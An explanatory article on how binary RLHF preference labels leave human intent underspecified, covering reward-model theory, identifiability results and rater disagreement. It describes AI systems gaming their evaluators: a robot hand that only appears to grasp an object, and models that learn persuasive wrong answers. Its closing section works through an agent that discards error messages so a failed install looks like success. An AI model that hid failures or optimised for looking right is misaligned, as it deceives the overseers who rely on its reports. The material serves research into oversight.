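# How binary preference labels leave human intent underspecified in the oversight of AI systems

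## What a preference label records and how it trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems, above all the language models behind chat assistants, on people's judgements of their output. In its usual form, a person called the rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the one they prefer. This mark, called a preference label, records which answer the rater preferred but not why or by how much. Developers use many thousands of these labels to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the first model to score well on those predictions. Part of the method's appeal is that, as Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. However, a label usually fits more than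 one account of what the rater wanted. The same label could mean that the rater wanted a correct answer or one that looked correct to them, and training can teach the model to aim for the second.

A user asks how to remove repeated entries from a list in the programming language Python while keeping the rest in their original order. Answer 1 has a heading, a confident explanation and a worked example. It recommends turning the list into a set (a Python collection that holds no duplicates) and then back into a list, and it shows 1, 2, 2, 3 becoming 1, 2, 3. Answer 2 is one line of code that uses a dictionary, which is correct but comes with no explanation. Answer 1 is wrong because a Python set does not keep track of order. Its example looks right only because the numbers were already in ascending order. Given 3, 1, 3, 2, the method will typically return 1, 2, 3 instead of 3, 1, 2. The rater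 has three minutes, runs neither piece of code, and clicks on answer 1. Answer 1 is a persuasive wrong answer, meaning an incorrect answer that a rater accepts as correct or prefers to a sound one.

The dataset now holds the prompt, the two answers and a single bit. The rater may have liked the explanation or the layout, or believed that the code worked, but the dataset doesn't record the reason. It doesn't record the strength of the preference either, so "slightly nicer to read" and "the other one is useless" produce the same entry. The dataset also doesn't show whether the rater was certain or nearly guessing, or whether they checked the code by trying it on an unsorted list.

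Some interfaces collect more than a binary choice. In the one Anthropic built for its early Claude models, raters placed their preference on an eight-point scale and could add notes on the conversation. But Lambert reports that the developers, like others, still reduced the scale to a binary signal before training the reward model. The label also does not record whether the chosen answer was any good. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often incorrect and only better than the alternative.

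### From clicks to a reward model

Preference training starts with a model that can already follow instructions. This model has been pretrained on a large body of text and then trained further on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Developers sample pairs of answers from the model, and raters label the pairs. Developers then use the labels to train a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into the score. The reward model for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became standard, was trained using about 33,000 prompts.

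A formula has to connect the number to the click. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, it assumes that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( k · ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward, k is how sharply the rater distinguishes between answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The choice becomes more predictable as the gap between the two rewards grows. With k set to 1, a gap of zero gives a 50% chance of preferring y₁, a gap of one gives 73% and a gap of three gives 95%. Textbooks generally leave k out and include its effect in the scale of r. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to both rewards does not change it.

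The formula can represent strength of preference, which a single label doesn't record. Over many comparisons, raters should nearly always agree when the gap in reward is large and split when it is small. The reward model therefore learns strength indirectly, from how often raters disagree. This works only if they disagree because they value the two answers about equally. There are provable results on how much can be inferred this way, even with unlimited labels.

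Fitting the reward model means making the observed clicks as probable as possible under the formula. For each labelled pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ( k · ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ) ),

and training lowers its average over the whole dataset. If the reward model puts the chosen answer 2 points ahead (again with k at 1), the loss is 0.13. If it puts the chosen answer 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13.

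For the Python pair, the loss falls when the reward model scores answer 1 above answer 2. The model can do this by rewarding headings, worked examples, a confident tone or length, but rewarding working code can't lower the loss on this pair. Other pairs in the dataset presumably favor working code, but the loss has no separate term for correctness, so the reward model learns whatever combination of features best predicts all the labels together.

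### From a reward model to a policy

A policy is a model's distribution over answers: how likely it is to give each possible answer to a prompt. The base policy, written π₀, is that distribution before preference training. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With nothing to hold it back, the policy would wander off into text unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where its scores mean little. Developers therefore add a penalty for distance from the base policy, and the training objective becomes

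maximise: average reward − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A larger β makes movement cheaper, and training shifts the policy further towards high reward. The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form:

π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( β · r(x, y) ) / Z(x).

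Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the optimised policy is proportional to the base policy times exp(βr). Written in terms of π_β, the objective is (1/β) · ( log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π_β) ). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_β, so π_β maximises the objective. Real training runs only approximate this ideal policy. The convention for β varies between papers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses exp(r/β), so a large β there means a small shift from the base policy, while *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the form above.

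To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the base policy gives the correct answer 2 in 80% of cases and the wrong answer 1 in the other 20%, and the reward model scores the wrong answer one point higher. The share of wrong answers rises to 40% at β = 1, 65% at β = 2, and 93% at β = 4. Every step of the procedure worked as designed. Training only multiplied the odds of an answer the base policy already gave, and an answer with zero probability would have stayed at zero.

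Developers can also apply pressure without further training. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N answers from the base policy, score them with the reward model and keep the highest. With the same invented numbers and N = 16, the user gets the wrong answer whenever it appears among the sixteen samples, which happens 97% of the time. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives the general formula. If a share Q of the base policy's answers score below a given answer, best-of-N multiplies that answer's probability by N · Q^(N−1), assuming that no two answers tie. This factor grows with reward, as exp(βr) does, but Q depends only on the answer's rank. Doubling every reward therefore leaves best-of-N unchanged, whereas in the formula for π_β it has the same effect as doubling β. The size of the reward gaps, which the rater never reported, affects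 π_β but not best-of-N.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization, which uses the same pairs of chosen and rejected answers but trains no separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for π_β to express the reward in terms of the policy, then substitutes that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. The policy's own probabilities, measured relative to the base policy's, therefore serve as the reward. Because the method uses the same click labels, those labels still leave out the same information.

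The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as a process in which teams keep updating the preference data, the prompts and the reward models.

### Thumbs up, thumbs down

Many chat products also collect a simpler signal, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. Like a preference label, it is one bit, but it records different information. A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt the rater preferred, even if the rater thought both were poor. A thumbs-down records that one answer fell short of the user's unstated standard. A strict user and an easygoing one can therefore give the same answer opposite ratings, even if they would rank any two answers the same way. However, single-answer labels let a user reject every answer, which a forced choice between two does not allow.

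Thumbs ratings and pairwise preferences also enter training differently. The Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one response's score from another's, but a thumbs rating covers only one response. In *Lecture 8* of the book's companion course, Lambert mentions that a separate algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can train on thumbs ratings directly. He adds that in practice almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings, reduced to a chosen and a rejected response, and keeps ratings separately. Neither kind of label records whether the person checked the answer, and this gap has had consequences in deployed products.

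### Where preference labels stand in 2026

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, RLHF was the main part of post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Lambert now calls it "just one piece". The main addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a mathematics problem is correct or whether code passes its tests. A test that ran both Python answers on 3, 1, 3, 2 would have failed answer 1 without any human judgement.

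Amazon's open recipe, *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), combines the two kinds of reward. It trains a model in eight stages, with mathematics and coding near the start and RLHF last, to improve open-ended qualities that have no hard check. Chang, Cheng and colleagues chose this order partly for safety, because a reward that the model can game does less damage if training spends less time on it, and they write that the preference reward in particular poses a real risk of this. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, reports that developers of reasoning and agent models often skip preference tuning.

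Preference labels are used for fewer kinds of tasks than they were three years ago. They are still used for work that nobody knows how to check automatically, which raters are also likely to find hard to check. AI models now supply many preference labels, and according to Lambert, the balance between human and AI labels used to train the latest models is not public.

### Intent and the three causes of underspecification

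Intent here means what the person wants from the system, including on points they cannot check themselves. The Python user wants a list in the right order even if they would never notice the error. A click is evidence of both intent and what the rater happened to notice. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward models learn what people approve of, and that a policy can exploit any difference between that and what is good for them.

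Underspecification means that several goals fit the training data equally well but lead to different behaviour. The Python label fits the goal "look right to me" directly. It also fits "be right" if the rater made a mistake, which the Bradley-Terry model allows for only as random noise. Scalable oversight is the wider problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. A rater with three minutes and no way to run the code faces a small instance of this problem. Casper and colleagues define scalable oversight a little more broadly, as effective supervision with limited resources and bandwidth.

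One cause of underspecification is that the label format leaves out how strong a preference is and the reasons for it. In an example from Casper and colleagues, actions of type A are always worth 1 to the rater, while actions of type B look worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. A wins 60% of the comparisons, and each win counts as one label regardless of its margin. A reward model that cannot tell the good cases of B from the bad ones will therefore rank A higher, although B averages 4 by the rater's own valuations. In the original example, the zeros are cases where the rater overlooked B's value, which is a second problem, but the arithmetic is the same if the zeros are accurate.

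The rater's limited knowledge is a separate cause, because raters cannot penalise errors they cannot see. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which raters used two-dimensional images to judge whether a simulated robotic hand was grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the raters' viewpoint and the object. In the images this looked the same as reaching for it, so a ten-point scale would not have helped the raters tell the difference.

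The remaining cause is gaps in coverage, meaning cases that nobody compared. Suppose the more confident answer was also the correct one in every labelled pair. Even if raters labelled every pair without a mistake, nobody could tell from the data whether to reward confidence or correctness. The two goals would lead to different labels only if the more confident answer in a pair were false, and the dataset has no such pair.

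These causes need different repairs. Asking raters why and how strongly they prefer an answer lets the label record more, but a rater who missed the bug in answer 1 will still prefer it. Letting that rater run the code on an unsorted list would have reversed the label without changing the format. More comparisons can fix a gap in coverage if somebody builds the missing pairs, but another hundred thousand labels from people who never run the code will repeat the same mistake and increase statistical confidence in it.

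## Theory: what comparisons reveal when the rater makes no systematic mistakes

A single preference label doesn't record how strongly the rater felt, but enough labels can recover this. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) considers a rater who knows the true value of every option and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, which allows for occasional mistakes. The paper proves that unlimited comparisons from such a rater determine the total reward of every course of action, up to one constant added to all of them. This constant doesn't change which option is best, so the comparisons also determine the optimal policy. Under these assumptions, binary labels can therefore establish what a person wants.

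The proof works because the logistic function σ is invertible. Each gap in reward gives its own probability of winning, and each probability strictly between 0 and 1 comes from exactly one gap. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap gives

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = (1/k) · log( p / (1 − p) ),

where p is the share of comparisons that y₁ wins. Suppose that raters who understand Python sets compare the two answers about removing duplicates thousands of times, and choose the working line of code 95% of the time. With k at 1, that answer is worth about 3 points more than the other. No single label contains this number. It comes from the occasions on which a well-informed rater picked the worse answer.

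Even without systematic mistakes, the labels leave some ambiguity. Chat raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so the rewards for each prompt include an unknown additive constant. If k is also unknown, the labels determine only the product of k and the reward, because a rater who responds strongly to small differences in reward produces the same data as one who responds weakly to large differences.

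Skalse and colleagues test whether the remaining ambiguity matters by checking whether any two reward functions that would produce the same data would also produce the same result in the developer's intended use. If so, the developer can safely learn either one. By this test, the unknown constant doesn't matter in RLHF. Adding c to every reward for prompt x multiplies both exp(βr) and Z(x) by exp(βc), so π_β doesn't change. An unknown k amounts to an unknown β, which developers choose anyway. But the constant does matter if a developer uses the scores to find the prompts on which the model does worst, because a score of 2 on one prompt and 5 on another may differ only by their constants.

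The guarantee also covers only what can happen in the environment where the rater compared behaviour. The comparisons place no constraint on the reward for anything impossible there, which is the coverage problem in mathematical form. Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data and a rater whose choices exactly match the learning algorithm's model of them, and they think the second assumption is unlikely to hold perfectly.

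### A rater who never slips

For learning strength of preference, a rater who sometimes makes mistakes is more useful than one who always picks the better option. Suppose A is worth 1, C is worth 0, and B is somewhere in between. A flawless rater always prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, whether B is worth 0.9 or 0.1, so no number of these comparisons can distinguish the two cases. The difference matters when choosing between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C. The coin flip is worth 0.5 on average, so B is the better choice if it is worth 0.9 and the worse one if it is worth 0.1.

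The difference lies in how the gap between two options determines the probability that the rater picks the better one. For a flawless rater, that probability is 1 for every positive gap, so the size of the gap can't be recovered from it. Skalse and colleagues find that noiseless comparisons therefore leave more ambiguity than Bradley-Terry comparisons do. Noise reveals the size of the gap only if the error rate depends on it. A rater who picks the worse option one time in ten, however far apart the two are, still reveals only the order. Real people presumably fit neither pattern exactly. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which concerns learning from demonstrations instead of comparisons, Skalse and Abate (2024) doubt that anyone will ever build a model of human behaviour that is free of misspecification.

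If there is no penalty for distance from the base policy, a language model should just give answer A, and the value of B is irrelevant. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) states that any two utility functions with the same ordering then lead to the same policies, but that this generally fails once there is a penalty. For example, suppose that the base policy gives A, B and C equally often and that β is 2. If B is worth 0.9, the optimised policy gives B in 42% of cases and C in 7%. If B is worth 0.1, it gives B in 13% and C in 10%. A flawless rater would give the same labels in both cases, because the order of the three answers is the same.

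If raters compare gambles as well as single outcomes, their preferences determine the value of every outcome up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. This is a classical result from utility theory that Skalse and colleagues extend to rewards. For example, a single binary label comparing B with the coin flip shows whether B is worth 0.9 or 0.1.

### Tasks that take several steps

When an agent navigates a building or works through a long computer task, raters often compare short segments of its actions. Researchers usually assume that raters prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that under this assumption, for some tasks, no number of preferences can recover the optimal policy.

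Knox and colleagues' most practical case concerns tasks of variable length. Suppose an agent in a maze receives −1 for every step until it finds the exit, so the best policy is to leave by the shortest route. Adding 2 to the reward for every step makes each step worth +1, so the best policy becomes never to leave. But if the rater only compares segments of equal length, this change raises the total reward of both segments by the same amount. The difference between the totals stays the same, so the rater chooses with the same probabilities as before. Bradley-Terry noise doesn't help, because it can reveal only the difference between the totals. Knox and colleagues report a dramatic instance of this problem in their own experiments.

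This does not contradict the theorem of Skalse and colleagues. Their rater may compare segments of different lengths, including one step against no step, and a rater who prefers no step has shown that the step has negative reward. Knox and colleagues instead assume that both segments are the same length. The same labelling format can therefore succeed or fail depending on which pairs the rater sees.

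Noiseless labels cause more trouble. In another of their examples, a safe action always pays 0, while a risky action has equal chances of a win and a loss of 10. If a win pays 11, the risky action averages 0.5 and is the right choice, but if a win pays 9, it averages −0.5 and the safe action is right. The rater sees only outcomes and prefers a win to safety and safety to a loss in both versions, so the labels don't show which action is right.

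This can also happen without chance. Suppose an agent can finish a task in one unpleasant step with a penalty of 1, or in two milder steps with a penalty of 0.4 each. The two-step route is better because its total penalty is 0.8. If the milder steps have a penalty of 0.6 each, the total is 1.2 and the two-step route is worse. A flawless rater who compares one step at a time prefers the mild step in both cases. Knox and colleagues show how to build a task of this kind for any fixed segment length.

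Most RLHF for language models treats a whole answer as one step, which is the simplest case in this range. Knox and colleagues point out that labels on single steps cannot identify the discount factor, the number that sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. For example, if raters compare a tutoring assistant's full solution with a leading question and judge each only by its immediate merit, their labels carry no information about how much the student would value understanding the method next week.

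Knox and colleagues propose that the rater might judge a segment by its regret, which is how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available, rather than by the sum of its rewards. If one two-step segment heads towards the exit of the maze and another heads away from it, both have a summed reward of −2, but only the first has no regret. The paper proves that preferences based on regret do identify the set of optimal policies, even without noise. It also reports that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward in a simple delivery game. This account assumes that the rater can recognise good decisions, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this will be less true where the rater has less expertise.

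Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that training people, or in some settings just rewording the question, moved their choices closer to the preference model the algorithm assumed. They also note that with single-step labels on language models, summed reward and regret differ little. Most of these counterexamples therefore matter little for a chatbot's individual answers and much more for agents whose work takes many steps and can stop early.

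### One medical fix against two gains in style

Chat training also involves a trade-off between prompts, because the same model has to answer all of them. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that ordinal feedback, which records only which answer is better, cannot resolve this trade-off. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, a gain worth 100, while model B improves the style on two other prompts, gains worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, even though model A is better overall by 99.6. Cardinal feedback, which also records how much better an answer is, would have shown that model A is the better choice.

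Their theorem is more general than the example. No algorithm that receives only ordinal comparisons can select the most preferred model for every set of available models and every preference. The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better answer to the second. Suppose one developer cares mostly about the first prompt and so prefers model 1, while another cares mostly about the second and prefers model 2. Both agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so they would supply identical datasets. The algorithm must therefore pick the same model for both developers, which is the wrong model for one of them. More labels would not help, because the two datasets would be identical at any size.

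A developer who could get both the medical fix and the better style in one model would not have to choose between them. The theorem matters because training keeps the policy near the base policy and because a network of limited size cannot improve everywhere at once. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during a run of direct preference optimization and found that 27% had a higher loss than at the start, even as the overall loss fell. This suggests that such tradeoffs occur, although a higher loss on one held-out label does not show that the model's answer got worse.

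The result of Skalse and colleagues is compatible with the theorem because the theorem assumes labels without noise. If the rater instead made errors as the Bradley-Terry model describes, with the same k on every prompt, and labelled every pair an unlimited number of times, the labels would determine all the reward gaps on a common scale. Those labels would be enough, because Whitfill and Slocum prove elsewhere in the same paper that a reward function known up to a positive scale and a constant for each prompt determines the developer's preferences over models. The difference between the two results is whether the frequency of a choice measures how much is at stake.

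Whitfill and Slocum argue that it does not. Suppose two answers differ only in an obvious spelling mistake, while in a second pair one answer gives sound health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Informed raters would pick the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model would infer two gaps of the same size. In the formula, k would have to be much larger for spelling than for medicine, and no one could tell this from the labels.

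This objection seems right, and large gaps would be a problem even if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly true. With k at 1, a gap of 10 produces one dissenting vote in about 22,000, and a gap of 20 produces one in about 485 million. No dataset people could collect would distinguish a gap of 20 from a gap of 100. Setting k to 0.05 makes the medical gap measurable, because raters then choose the fix about 99.3% of the time. But raters then split 50.25% to 49.75% on each gain in style, and telling that from an even split would take roughly 160,000 labels per pair.

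Whitfill and Slocum also point out that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any given pair, which isn't enough to estimate a frequency. A reward model partly overcomes this by pooling information across pairs. If thousands of pairs differ mainly in whether the answer contains a spelling mistake, their labels together show how often raters prefer the answer without one. But pooling only works if the reward model groups pairs in which the gap between the answers is similar, and for a rare and serious medical error there are few similar pairs to pool.

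The theorem concerns trade-offs across prompts, so it covers less than its use in debates about deceptive AI might suggest. Both developers in the proof judge every pair correctly, and their labels contain no mistakes for a model to exploit. The goals "be right" and "look right to me" conflict in a different way, because they rank answers to the same prompt differently. For the Python question, a developer who wants working code prefers answer 2, while answer 1 better serves the goal of convincing a hurried rater. The theorem does not show that training will select the convincing answer. Whitfill and Slocum go on to collect and train on willingness to pay, but that measure would not fix the Python case by itself, since a rater who missed the bug might well offer more money for answer 1.

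The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that every algorithm fails for some preferences, but not how common those preferences are. If one available model gives the better answer to every prompt, ordinal labels are enough to find it.

### Raters who want different things

Whitfill and Slocum deliberately consider one developer's preferences. A real dataset mixes labels from many people, and the reward model usually receives them without the raters' names or circumstances. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed.

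They illustrate the problem with an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Some students need to hear about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for people on low incomes, but 80% of the users come from richer families and would prefer to read about something else. To use invented numbers, suppose mentioning the grant makes the answer 1 point worse for each richer student and 20 points better for each poorer student. The mention then improves the answer by 3.2 points on average. But if all students choose the answer they prefer, the one that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it lower.

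Adding Bradley-Terry noise makes this result less extreme but does not reverse it. With k = 1, the richer students choose the answer with the grant 27% of the time and the poorer students choose it almost always, so it wins 42% of comparisons overall. Raising the benefit to the poorer students from 20 points to 200 leaves the figure at 42%, because their votes were already nearly unanimous. Fitting one Bradley-Terry model to the pooled votes treats the disagreement between the two groups as noise around a single shared opinion.

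Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in such cases, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates the same way. This ranking can be wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose six out of ten raters prefer a short answer A to a longer answer B, and B to a very long answer C. The other four prefer B to C and C to A. The table gives one set of values that fits these preferences.

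| Answer | Value to each of the six | Value to each of the four | Average value | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

A has the highest average value and wins head-to-head comparisons against both B and C, but the reward model ranks B first because everyone agrees that B is better than C. Without C in the dataset, the reward model ranks A first. A developer who adds a bad answer to the comparisons, perhaps to improve coverage, can therefore change which of the good answers the AI system learns to give.

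The six raters could also get the result they want by lying. If they claim to prefer C to B, B's score falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to lie, which is well known from the study of voting.

If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every answer, independently for each one, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value under mild conditions. Ordinary inconsistency may fit this description, but differences in students' incomes do not, because income affects the value of one kind of answer much more than the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons of every pair are not enough to identify the ranking by average value. They therefore warn developers not to treat a reward model's scores as average utilities.

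One test of the problem in practice used a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had labelled half of it for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, but a reward model trained on both halves gets no information about which instruction applied to which label. The test counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a model. This happened on 52.4% of the prompts after training on the helpfulness labels alone, 3.7% after training on the harmlessness labels alone, and 25.1% after training on both.

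Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer, to register disagreement. When they ranked answers by the low end of that range, the rate fell to 13.4%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. Both models learned from the same labels, so the standard way of fitting them had discarded some usable information about where the raters' goals conflicted, though the new method still can't determine whose goal should take priority.

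Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average value this kind of pooling can lose. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, for the population on which the method does worst. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each user chooses by their own Bradley-Terry model with sharpness k. If every user supplies just one comparison, then no method whatsoever can guarantee a distortion below

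(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

At k = 5 this comes to about 2.5, so for some populations even the best method may deliver only about 40% of the available average utility. The loss arises because σ is curved, so a strong preference adds less to the vote than its size warrants. If votes rose linearly with utility, their totals would reveal the average.

RLHF has a worse guarantee. Gölz and colleagues put its worst-case distortion at roughly k or more when there is no penalty for distance from the base policy. When that distance is limited, they find that the distortion can grow exponentially with k, and that it has no bound if the two answers in a pair are sampled in a correlated way. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in head-to-head votes, achieves a distortion of about k/2, essentially the best possible.

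These are worst-case results, and the high figures for RLHF are now in dispute. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, re-examines the exponential result for a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards, focusing on the mismatch between the answers that raters compared and the answers that the base policy gives. Its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", and Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The limit for users who each supply a single comparison applies to any method, so a better analysis of RLHF cannot remove it.

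Gölz and colleagues observe that if one Bradley-Terry user compared each pair many times, the labels would recover that user's utilities up to a constant. But *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that even a platform with a great many comparisons may struggle to collect repeated ones from any single user, and that one user's data does not necessarily help with learning what another wants. Recording who gave each label is easy, but it does not help much if most people label only a few pairs.

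### How much one label carries

Most of these theorems assume unlimited labels, and Skalse and colleagues leave open how much information a dataset of a given size contains. A rough count is possible for the simplest question, which of two answers is better. Suppose the two are equally likely to be the better one beforehand and that raters are right with probability p, with errors that are independent of one another. Information theory then puts the most that one label can carry at

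1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits.

Small drops in a rater's accuracy greatly reduce the information in each label. A perfect rater supplies one bit per label, a rater who is right 75% of the time supplies about 0.19 bits, and one who is right 60% of the time supplies about 0.03. A hundred thousand labels at 75% accuracy therefore hold at most about 19,000 bits about which answers are better, and the same number at 60% accuracy hold at most about 2,900.

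Collecting more labels averages out this kind of noise. If eleven raters who are each right 75% of the time vote on the same pair, the majority is right about 97% of the time. If each rater is right only 60% of the time, matching that accuracy takes about 81 votes. Estimating the size of the gap between the two options takes more votes than finding its direction, and the standard error is larger for stronger preferences. If a hundred votes split 75 to 25, the Bradley-Terry estimate of the gap is 1.1 with a standard error of about 0.23. If they split 99 to 1, the estimate is 4.6 with a standard error of about 1.

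Correcting errors by combining raters' votes depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that one pair in four contains a persuasive wrong answer that fools every rater, and that everyone judges the remaining pairs correctly. Each rater is still 75% accurate. But on the misleading pairs, all eleven raters vote for the wrong answer, and the unanimous vote looks like a strong preference for it.

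## Theory: what comparisons reveal when the rater cannot check everything

More labels average out random slips but reinforce any mistake that all the raters share. Suppose that raters can't check answers and go by appearance. They believe that polished answers are correct 80% of the time and plain ones 60%, but the true rates are 40% and 70%. They care only about correctness, so if a correct answer is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0, they value a polished answer at 0.8 and a plain one at 0.6. With k at 5, the Bradley-Terry formula gives σ(5 × 0.2), so they choose the polished answer about 73% of the time. Solving for the reward gap from these choices gives polished answers a 0.2 advantage, although their true value is 0.3 lower than that of plain ones. Raters who knew the true rates would have chosen the polished answer only 18% of the time.

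With a hundred labels, the estimated gap would be 0.2, give or take 0.09, and with ten thousand the margin would shrink to 0.009. The true value of −0.3 is far outside both ranges. If the base policy gives the two kinds of answer equally often, 55% of its answers are correct, but raters believe 70% are. Training at β = 20 makes 98% of the answers polished. Raters then believe almost 80% are correct, but the true share has fallen to about 41%.

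The labels contain no sign of the problem, because raters who didn't care about correctness and valued polish itself at 0.2 would also choose the polished answer 73% of the time. The percentages are invented, and only experiments can show how far real raters overrate polish. But apart from overrating polish, these imaginary raters are close to ideal, since they know what they want and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

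### What the rater sees and what happened

The example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes a system that learned from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. OpenAI fixed the problem with the hand by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Raters still gave binary labels, but they could now see whether the hand was grasping the ball.

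Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a general model of such cases. A trajectory s is everything that happens while the system works on a task, and its return G(s) is its total reward by the rater's own values. The rater sees only an observation o, such as a video or a log, and several trajectories may produce the same one. On seeing o, the rater forms a belief B(s | o), which is the probability they assign to each trajectory that might explain it. These probabilities make up the belief matrix B, with a row for every observation and a column for every trajectory. Multiplying B by the returns gives the value that the rater expects behind each observation:

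(B·G)(o) = the sum over all s of B(s | o) · G(s).

The rater then chooses between two observations by the usual formula, using these expected values:

P(o preferred to o′) = σ( k · ( (B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′) ) ).

Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything. It therefore credits each trajectory with the value that the rater assigned to the observation. If O(s) is the observation that trajectory s produces, unlimited labels lead the algorithm to learn

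G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)),

up to an added constant. Training then maximises the average of G_obs, written J_obs, instead of the average of G, written J. In other words, it maximises how good the behaviour looks to the rater.

The rater can overestimate or underestimate how good a trajectory is. For a trajectory s, Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error as E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and the underestimation error as E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)). A policy's overestimation and underestimation errors are the averages of these over the trajectories it produces.

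### Hidden errors and needless effort

In the paper's main example, an agent working in a user's terminal installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on it. The rater sees only the log. Working drivers are worth 1 point, a working copy of CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt to install CUDA subtracts 5. The agent can also add a few characters to the command to discard error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The rater dislikes hidden failures more than open ones, so hiding a failure subtracts a further r points.

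Suppose that the log shows working drivers and nothing about CUDA. The agent may have stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the failure, for a total of −4 − r. If the rater gives the second explanation a probability of p_hide, the log looks worth 1 − p_hide · (5 + r). An open failure is worth −4. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than admitting it whenever

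p_hide < 5 / (5 + r).

When r is 1, the threshold is 83%, so a rater who thinks the agent is 80% likely to be hiding a failure will still reward it. The chance of an innocent explanation makes a silent log look slightly better than a known failure.

Now suppose that the CUDA installation works half the time and that p_hide is 50%. An open attempt is worth 3.5 points on average and one that discards error messages is worth 3, but the rater sees the second as worth 4.5. Training therefore selects the second, and the average overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher. The definition concerns the false beliefs that the policy causes and the reward it gains from them, so it applies whether or not the agent intends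 to deceive.

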